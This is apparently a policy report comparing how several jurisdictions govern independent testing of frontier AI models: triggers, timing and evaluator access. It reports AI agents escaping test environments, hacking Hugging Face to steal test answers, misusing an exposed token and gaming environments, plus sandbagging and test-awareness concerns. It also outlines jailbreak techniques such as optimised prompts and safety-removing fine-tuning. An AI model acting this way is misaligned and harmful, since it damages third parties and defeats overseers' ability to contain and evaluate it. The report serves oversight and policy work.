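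The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.

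The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, a far greater deterrent than California's $1 million. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so in most cases the Commission would be testing one that people already use. Withdrawing the model would come too late if its weights had already been published.

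The first test of these powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed escapes from tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue, however, that the Act does not apply to these tests.

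Their argument rests on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's accidental escape does not fit that definition well, even if the agent then attacks a real company.

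The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's case would also be easier if the company already sold the model it was testing. If the lawyers' reading prevails, European law will apply to a frontier model only once it is on the market, however long the developer has been using it internally. The EU could punish a company after release for inadequate tests, but would have trouble supervising the tests themselves.

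### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not models that a developer only researches or uses internally. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots.

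The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else. Officials usually test the service too before it opens, unlike in Europe. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had put batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. Officials can ask for changes or decline to complete the filing, and the service cannot lawfully launch without it. They mainly need to use the service as a customer would, so they can test it without access to the weights.

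TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, shows what the assessment measures. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 but kept its general approach.

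These pass marks are better suited to controlling public speech than to preventing a catastrophe. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, but one correct set of instructions for making a nerve agent could be too many. The tests also measure how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, so they do not show what it could do if someone removed them. Under TC260-003, companies should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but the document sets no test for these dangers.

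China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could cover a model's development, which the 2023 measures leave out. The regulator already has an approval process in which it can require tests, so it could add dangerous-capability evaluations without creating a new one.

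### The United Kingdom

British law does not require developers to use the AI Security Institute, one of the best-known testing bodies. The institute, part of the government's science ministry, tests frontier models before release under agreements with their developers. These agreements determine which models it receives, when it receives them and how deeply it can examine them. The institute cannot demand a model or block a release.

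In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute before release. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

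The White House reversed its request within about two weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that American developers could again give the institute early access. Britain had meanwhile lost access to new American models, though its policy had not changed and its tests were not at fault. A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling the models in Britain, but it might have forced the companies to choose between the two governments.

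### The five answers compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. New York's entries describe the law that takes effect in January 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Is testing mandatory? | Must an outsider do it? | When? | With what access? | Can a release be stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | No, but government bodies test models that companies submit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | By agreement, often with model safeguards reduced or removed for CAISI | Not under the order, though officials have asked for delays |
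| California | Indirectly, through the company's own framework | No | Results due before or at release | Not specified | No, only penalties afterwards |
| New York | Indirectly, through the company's own framework | No | Results due before or at release | Not specified | No, only penalties afterwards |
| European Union | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not under the Act; yes under the voluntary Code, with two exceptions | Before release under the Code; the Act sets no exact date | Adequate access under the Code; the Commission can demand more | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
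| China | Yes, for public services that can influence opinion | The company may assess itself, and officials usually test too | Before the service opens to the public | Mainly use of the service | Yes, by declining to complete the filing |
| United Kingdom | No | No, but the AI Security Institute tests models that companies submit | Usually before release | By agreement | No |

None of these jurisdictions legally requires an independent party to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its release. China can block a launch, but its review focuses mainly on content. The EU's rules do cover dangerous capabilities, but they let the developer test its own model.

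## Deciding which models must be tested, and when

A law requiring independent testing for dangerous capabilities would have to define which models it covers and when the tests are due. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold divides models into two groups. Any threshold will therefore misclassify some models, but lawmakers can choose whether to err on the side of testing too many or too few.

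### Counting the computing

Most existing thresholds count training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, using a rule of thumb for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the weights, and the active ones are those the model uses on any given piece of text. Tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from, often parts of words. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the software works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

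6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This total, 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American states' threshold of 10^26. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever scores well. If the developer spent another 7.2 × 10^25 operations on that stage, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold too. A law that sets a threshold must therefore specify which training stages count toward it.

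A compute threshold is a convenient trigger because it affects few companies. Belfield observed in 2025 that only a handful could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is an objective measure and allows early intervention. It rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause in development because they can miss unknown risks, but it would use their results to adjust the compute threshold.

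Supporters of compute limits disagree widely about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Two of them would ban the model in the example, and the other two would allow it under licensing or monitoring.

A more serious problem is that compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in any one training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet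 机器之心. Compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments and preparing data.

The disclosure leaves open whether every leading Claude model falls below the American threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes later training and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that the disclosure says only "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. That reading is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing thresholds rely on figures companies report themselves.

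As technology changes, a fixed compute threshold will cover ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so ordinary models will eventually exceed a threshold that was set at the frontier. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, so models below the threshold can acquire them. If an ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it will take 10^26 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after three.

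Developers can also stay below a threshold without inventing a better training method. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways to do so, including training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, and using more computing when the model answers. None of the regimes it surveys imposes a duty based on the computing a model uses after training.

### Measuring capability instead

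A capability threshold addresses the danger more directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds in their own safety frameworks to decide when stronger controls apply. But a regulator cannot know whether a model has crossed a threshold until someone tests it. The practical answer is to screen many models with a short test and fully evaluate those that do well. Even screening may become difficult. In November, the testing organisation METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

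OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using an earlier measurement, pretraining loss, which developers know before reinforcement learning begins. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pachocki wants companies to use it to set common limits on their own progress and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Pretraining loss could in principle also trigger an outside test.

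Figures from Kaplan's post, reported by 机器之心, show why loss alone would be a bad trigger for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's overall capability index (149 versus 137) because it had learned much more through reinforcement learning. A rule that required tests for models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss.

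Anthropic's index is its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A company could look weak on such an index only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results. But general scores can miss specialised dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and mediocre in most others.

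Their own definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. This limit keeps the number of audits manageable, but it suits audits of leading companies better than tests for a particular danger. A model that can help make a pathogen is no safer once better models exist, so the threshold for dangerous capabilities should stay at a fixed level of ability even as the best models improve.

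### Company size and number of users

Regulators can also base the testing requirement on the size of the company. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes an American law covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test covers a well-funded developer that has not yet sold anything. But a developer with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt, however capable its model.

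Financial thresholds are easy to audit and spare small companies the cost of testing. They are reasonable for duties such as publishing a safety plan, which takes staff time regardless of the model's capabilities, but they are a weak way to choose models for dangerous-capability evaluation, because a small company below the threshold can further train someone else's powerful model.

The number of users works better as a trigger for repeat tests than for the initial one, because a model has no public users before release and a single user may be enough for a biological attack. User numbers matter more for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot. The EU's AI Act treats a model's reach as one sign of systemic risk and presumes that reach is high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

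A workable rule would combine these measurements, but a model would not have to meet them all. Models above a low compute threshold would take the screening test, and those with strong results would then undergo a full evaluation. The regulator could also require testing of a specialised model below the threshold if it had evidence of danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, which would help keep a low threshold from burdening developers of harmless models.

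### The Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, with their safeguards turned off. They attacked the company, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours.

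An OpenAI team had seen in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which model the attacker had used. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it had investigated and found that the agents were its own (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). On 20 July, OpenAI had described another incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, 2026,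 *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Anthropic later disclosed that its agents had also escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and that the main one was a research model OpenAI used only internally. A duty to test before public release would not have applied to that model.

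The break-in happened during a dangerous-capability evaluation, so earlier testing alone would not have prevented it either. A law that requires more of these tests without requiring developers to contain them could cause more accidents. Developers should also have to stop a test and notify the regulator when an agent first leaves its environment. If that duty had existed in May, OpenAI would have had to report the problem about seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

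### Choosing the moment

A regulator can require checks at several points, and each allows testers to examine something different.

| Moment | What testers can examine | Harm that may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training plan, security and containment | None from this model |
| During training | Unfinished versions of the model | Theft of weights, or an escape by agents practising tasks |
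| Before internal deployment | The finished model, before staff rely on it | Accidents during training or the developer's own tests |
| Before public release | The version customers will use, with its safeguards | Accidents or misuse during months of internal work |
| After a major update | The changed model and its new tools | Harm from the earlier version |

Inspectors can't test a model's capabilities before it is trained, but they can check whether the company is ready for the model it expects to build. Companies can delay training to make time for this. In November, Anthropic announced that it would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks while it worked on protecting weights and on alignment, the effort to make models act as intended. During training, pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be, Kaplan says. An unexpectedly low loss could therefore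 justify holding the first outside test earlier, even though loss makes a poor threshold.

OpenAI's investigation gives another reason to examine models during training. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed. Testers who see only the finished model may notice this behavior without learning what caused it, and by then the developer may have trained other models the same way.

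The most important addition to current practice would be a test before internal deployment. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An examiner who sees only models that are about to be released will miss the strongest one, which may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company.

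Anthropic's framework would partly close this gap by requiring a risk report at least every six months, including any internal models substantially riskier than the public ones. But a model put into internal use the day after one report could be used for almost six months before the next. Kaplan also supports a pause of a few days before a new frontier model starts doing AI research, so that evaluators can examine it. That is a much better time to test, though a few days may be too short for a full evaluation.

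Companies would object that they create new versions constantly and cannot wait for an outsider to test each one. A regulator could therefore require the early test only for models that are clearly stronger than any it has already examined, or that will have more freedom to act without supervision. Companies could use minor versions immediately and report them later.

### When a release is permanent

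Testing after release is especially risky for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also cannot update those copies remotely, monitor them for misuse or cut off a dangerous user's access.

The full evaluation must therefore finish before publication. Testers need to examine the model without its safeguards and after further training of the kind a malicious user could afford, and they should leave a safety margin for later improvements in tools. A hosted model that narrowly passes can go on sale while testers keep monitoring it, but an open model has to remain acceptable for as long as people can run it. One compromise is to offer the model through an online service first and publish the weights several months later if no serious problem appears.

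Delaying the release of open models also holds back defenders, who use them too. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". This is a good argument for releasing models that pass testing, and for giving defenders early access to some that fail. It is a weaker argument for publishing a model before testing it, since attackers would get the same file on the same day.

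### Small updates and new tools

A duty to retest after every "major" update gives companies a reason to make several small ones instead. For example, a law might require a new test when a model scores at least five points above the company's previous best. Anthropic's 2026 releases scored 169.9 (Fable 5), 174.6 (Fable 5.1), 177.4 (Opus 5.5) and 179.4 (Fable 5.2). None of the increases, of 4.7, 2.8 and 2.0 points, would trigger a test, although they total 9.5 points.

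The remedy is to compare each model with the last one that testers examined. If they had examined Fable 5, then Opus 5.5, which scored 7.5 points higher, would have required a new test. Anthropic's proposed rule for publishing test results instead compares a new model with those the company has already deployed, so a series of small improvements might never count as "materially more capable". The proposal does sensibly treat weaker safeguards as a reason for new documentation, even if the model is no more capable.

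New tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous, so testers should give it stronger tools than the developer plans to offer and record which ones they used. A later product built on the same model would need a new test only if it offered stronger tools than those used in the test, or let the model use much more computing on a task.

Outside companies will sometimes add tools to a model without the developer's knowledge, so test results should also have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

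### Recognising a bad trigger

If a trigger is too broad, evaluators receive more models than they can examine and find almost nothing. Suppose 200 models a year trigger testing, 10 of them are dangerous, and evaluators can examine 20 properly. If they divide their time among all 200, each model gets a tenth of the attention it needs. A screening test that flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones would leave them about 19 to examine, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

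A trigger that is too narrow is harder to notice, because the regulator never tests the models it misses. The regulator may learn that one is dangerous only after an accident or when a user discovers what it can do. It should therefore also test a random sample of models below the threshold. This could reveal a very bad threshold, but it could not prove that a threshold is safe. If the regulator tested 100 models and found none dangerous, up to about 3% of the rest could still be dangerous, at the usual 95% level of confidence, or about 30 in 1,000.

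The regulator also needs the power to change the threshold quickly. Anthropic proposes reviewing it at least once a year. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow fourfold between annual reviews.

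## Giving outside evaluators enough access

Once a model has triggered a test, the result depends heavily on what its developer lets the evaluators see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for giving evaluators more access. Under black-box access, evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, which Casper and colleagues compare to judging a program without reading or changing its source code. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access adds a full view, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers the documents, data and test results that explain how the company built the model. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside evaluators of the leading private models had received only black-box access and some summary documents.

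### Six rungs

Access is easier to discuss as a ladder with narrower rungs, each of which answers a question that the others cannot.

| What evaluators get | A question that only this access can answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What will the product do for a customer, with its model safeguards on? |
| Queries with model safeguards off | What can the model do for someone who gets past the safeguards? |
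| The model's reasoning text | Did the model write that it was failing a task on purpose? |
| The right to fine-tune | Can cheap retraining bring out a dangerous ability? |
| Internal activations or weights | Does the model register that it is in a test, even if it never writes this down? |
| Training records, internal test results and staff interviews | Did the company's own tests find something worse? |

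*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats ordinary queries as the minimum access for an informative audit. They show what customers will get, are easy to repeat, require no theory of how the model works, and reveal fewer secrets than deeper access would. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 1.25 × 10^14 such sequences, so an evaluator making a million queries a day would need more than 340,000 years to try them all.

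When a model refuses a request, evaluators also cannot tell whether it could have carried it out. Companies can turn off the filters that screen prompts and answers, but the model itself may still refuse, so evaluators also need a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests.

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text can reveal sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it could, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Evaluators can't tell from the reasoning text alone whether the newer model notices tests less often or notices them without mentioning it.

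Access to a model's activations might give evaluators stronger evidence than queries alone. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for information in them. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. With queries alone, an evaluator can only collect conversations and look for pandering. If no probe can detect from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers. It isn't proof, because the probe may be too weak.

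Access to the internals also makes attacks more efficient. With it, software can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and some of the prompts it finds look like gibberish that no human tester would think of. Researchers have found such prompts on open models and used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Evaluators without white-box access can do the same, but they can't count on an attack working on a different model.

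Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A helpful-only version made by the developer also shows some of what the model can do without that training, but evaluators who can fine-tune the model themselves may bring out abilities that the developer did not look for.

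Records and interviews let evaluators examine the company's reasoning as well as the model. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company's judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its model. Querying the model would not have revealed this, but an evaluator who knows it can ask how the company chose the 16 and what it asked them.

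A company can grant the last level of access without granting the earlier ones, so the levels don't have a strict order. But one level is a poor substitute for another. For example, an evaluator who had the whole training dataset but couldn't see the model's internals would still struggle to find a hidden trigger.

### Standards that evaluators have proposed

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access and matches them to the wording of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining the term.

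- AL1 includes a helpful-only version, the reasoning text, the option of turning filters off and basic information about training and safeguards. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, more detail on the company's own tests, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. It suits models with a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 adds activations, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports. It suits models whose release depends on the result.

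The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more.

Access to log-probabilities can save evaluators a lot of testing. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 1,000 times will miss it about 90% of the time. A million users making the same request would see it about 100 times. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear.

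Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now, which is a fair judgement because developers have already provided fine-tuning and log-probabilities in other settings. The case for AL3 is less certain, because no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a minimum standard called AEF-1. It requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluators are assessing, which is open to interpretation. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for a version of the model as close as possible to the product and another without filters or safety training. It discloses in its reports which versions it had and says when its access was too limited for a sound judgement.

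Companies prefer more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". By contrast, a draft of the European Commission's rules for its own evaluations would have covered weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a company gives its employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed the draft partly because clear terms would limit legal disputes over what the Commission may see.

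Any law should list the specific types of access it requires rather than rely on labels such as "grey-box" or "AL1", because experts define them differently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues do not. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but moves the raw reasoning text from AL1 to AL2. A company could therefore promise "AL1 access" and still withhold the reasoning text.

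### What companies have granted

Evaluators have usually had little time. The longest continuous access any evaluator had to GPT-5 before its 2025 release was two to three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. The Code's 20 business days amount to four weeks. In less time than that, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

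The table compares the access to two OpenAI models with a pilot that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Pilot at four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Several, including CAISI and the AI Security Institute | METR, in the evaluation it published in June 2026 | METR |
| Model version | Early versions | The final version and a "railfree" one | The most capable internal models |
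| Deepest access to the model | A helpful-only version, and reasoning text for some evaluators | The railfree version and raw reasoning text | Raw reasoning text |
| Inside information | Selected test results | Answers to a questionnaire | A wide range, including how staff used and monitored AI |
| Control over publication | OpenAI reviewed and approved reports | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve | No veto, but companies could redact their information or withdraw |

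None of the evaluators in these arrangements listed fine-tuning or activations as part of their access. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for both cyber and biological risk, and described the GPT-5.6 models as a meaningful step up in cyber capability. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, that would have been a reason to let evaluators fine-tune Sol.

Companies sometimes show government testers more of their defences. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the AI Security Institute and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details such as known weaknesses and the scores the filters assign. This lets testers target likely gaps instead of guessing how the filters work.

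For the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argues that few outside organisations have the infrastructure for such large experiments. It changed its procedure in response to the reviews and published which recommendations it had rejected and why. This is a sensible way to check an expensive experiment, but reviewers who cannot run their own version will find it harder to discover what the company failed to try.

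Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. One of the contract excerpts OpenAI published in the same post requires evaluators to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. It also counts the outputs of unreleased versions as OpenAI's confidential information. Helpful-only versions are normally never released, so the most worrying results could stay confidential even after the ordinary model is released. OpenAI has approved several reports and describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpt does not prevent it from refusing approval for other reasons.

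METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies can accept looser terms. The four participating companies could not veto the public report, which concluded that their internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. But METR let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. To its credit, METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

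### Protecting weights and trade secrets

Developers' most serious objection is that evaluators could steal or leak a model. Hurel and colleagues, in work for the defence think tank RUSI that Google supported, note that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The LLaMA leak is a good reason not to give evaluators copies of a model's weights, and they rarely need them. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface must be designed carefully, because some combinations of internal numbers that seem harmless would let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers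 contest particular requests and having a third party decide the dispute.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of each kind of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because someone could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Ordinary queries are among the least dangerous, but even they allow distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers. Paying customers can attempt this too, so a developer gains little extra protection by refusing queries to an evaluator whose activity it can monitor. A helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, needs tighter limits because an imitation of it might not refuse them either.

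Evaluators who need direct access to a model's weights can work on the developer's premises, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. A room with no outside connection makes it much harder to remove a file. But working there also puts the evaluators' questions on the developer's machines, where the company could study them and train the next model to pass. OpenAI offers not to retain evaluators' data when necessary, and SecureBio forbids companies to train on its tests. SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. That check is harder to maintain if every task has to pass through the developer's computers.

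Isolated computing environments, such as secure enclaves, could reduce the problem. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where the evaluator's tests can run on the developer's model without either party seeing the other's material. But Charnock and colleagues say that such tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before they can work reliably at this scale. In a simpler method, evaluators write their tests using a mock model, and the developer runs them on the real one. The evaluators then have to trust that the developer used the right model and returned all the results.

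Training records raise a different problem, because a competitor could use a description of the data and methods without obtaining the weights. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass on what they have learned. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. Other industries already protect secrets with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically.

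Companies can also ask for security checks on the evaluators' staff. These checks are reasonable for people who will see model weights or weapons-related results, but a company that runs them itself could use them to exclude its critics. A public authority should run them instead, although a government might clear only its own citizens and shut out foreign experts.

### Dangerous findings and dangerous tests

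An evaluator's full report might explain how to get past a filter or contain instructions for growing a pathogen, so nobody should publish all of it at once. With staged publication, the regulator and the developer receive the full findings immediately, the developer fixes urgent weaknesses, and the public then gets a version without the hazardous details. But the developer also gains time to prepare its defence, and may fix only the examples in the report. The regulator should therefore set the publication date in advance and let the evaluators retest the fixes with new examples.

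SecureBio's rules show how to limit redaction. Developers may point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Outside evaluators can also lose control of a test, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in. In late July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested models from OpenAI and another company on simulated networks, with cyber filters off and internet access on. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of them. In one, it used a GitHub access token that the other company's agent had left exposed. The institute detected the activity after three days and contained it within about an hour. Separately, the testing company Irregular connected its test environment to the internet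 by mistake. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site.

OpenAI responded by reviewing how it handles requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. The incidents justify this, but a company that decides case by case could also refuse the tests it expects to fail. A law could instead set containment rules for both developers and outside evaluators, and require developers to give access to any authorised evaluator who meets them.

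### The cost of waiting

Four weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are about to release their own models. Charnock and colleagues add that the model may change so much during that time that the results no longer apply to the product. Evaluators can reduce both problems by doing most of their work on a near-final version and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

Standard contracts and a staff member assigned to help the evaluators would save time before the test starts. Access to log-probabilities can shorten the test, but more documents will not help evaluators who have only a week to read them.

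### A minimum package

A law could require the following for every model that goes through a full evaluation:

1. The version the company intends to release, and a helpful-only version with the filters off.
2. The raw reasoning text, log-probabilities and enough queries to repeat each test.
3. Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own examples, with the weights kept on the developer's servers.
4. The standing instructions that the product gives the model, its tools, a description of its safeguards and of hazardous material in its training data, and all internal test results on the dangers in question.
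5. Interviews with staff who trained and tested the model.
6. At least 20 business days, counted from the day the access works properly.
7. A full report to the regulator and a public version, with redactions only for defined secrets and hazardous details.

This is roughly AL2 with interviews and fuller internal results. The public version should also let readers judge the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends disclosing the system tested, its tools, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results.

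Routine access should exclude activations and weights until outside evaluators have shown that they can examine them securely on closed models. The regulator should still be able to demand access to them, on the developer's premises if necessary, when other evidence conflicts or a model appears to be hiding its abilities. The developer should keep an unchanged copy of each version tested, so that a second team can repeat a test if its result is disputed.

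Any fixed list of the types of access evaluators need will become outdated as testing methods improve. The draft European rules suggest giving outside evaluators any form of access that the developer's own testers have. A developer that builds a better tool for examining its models would then have to let the evaluators use it too.

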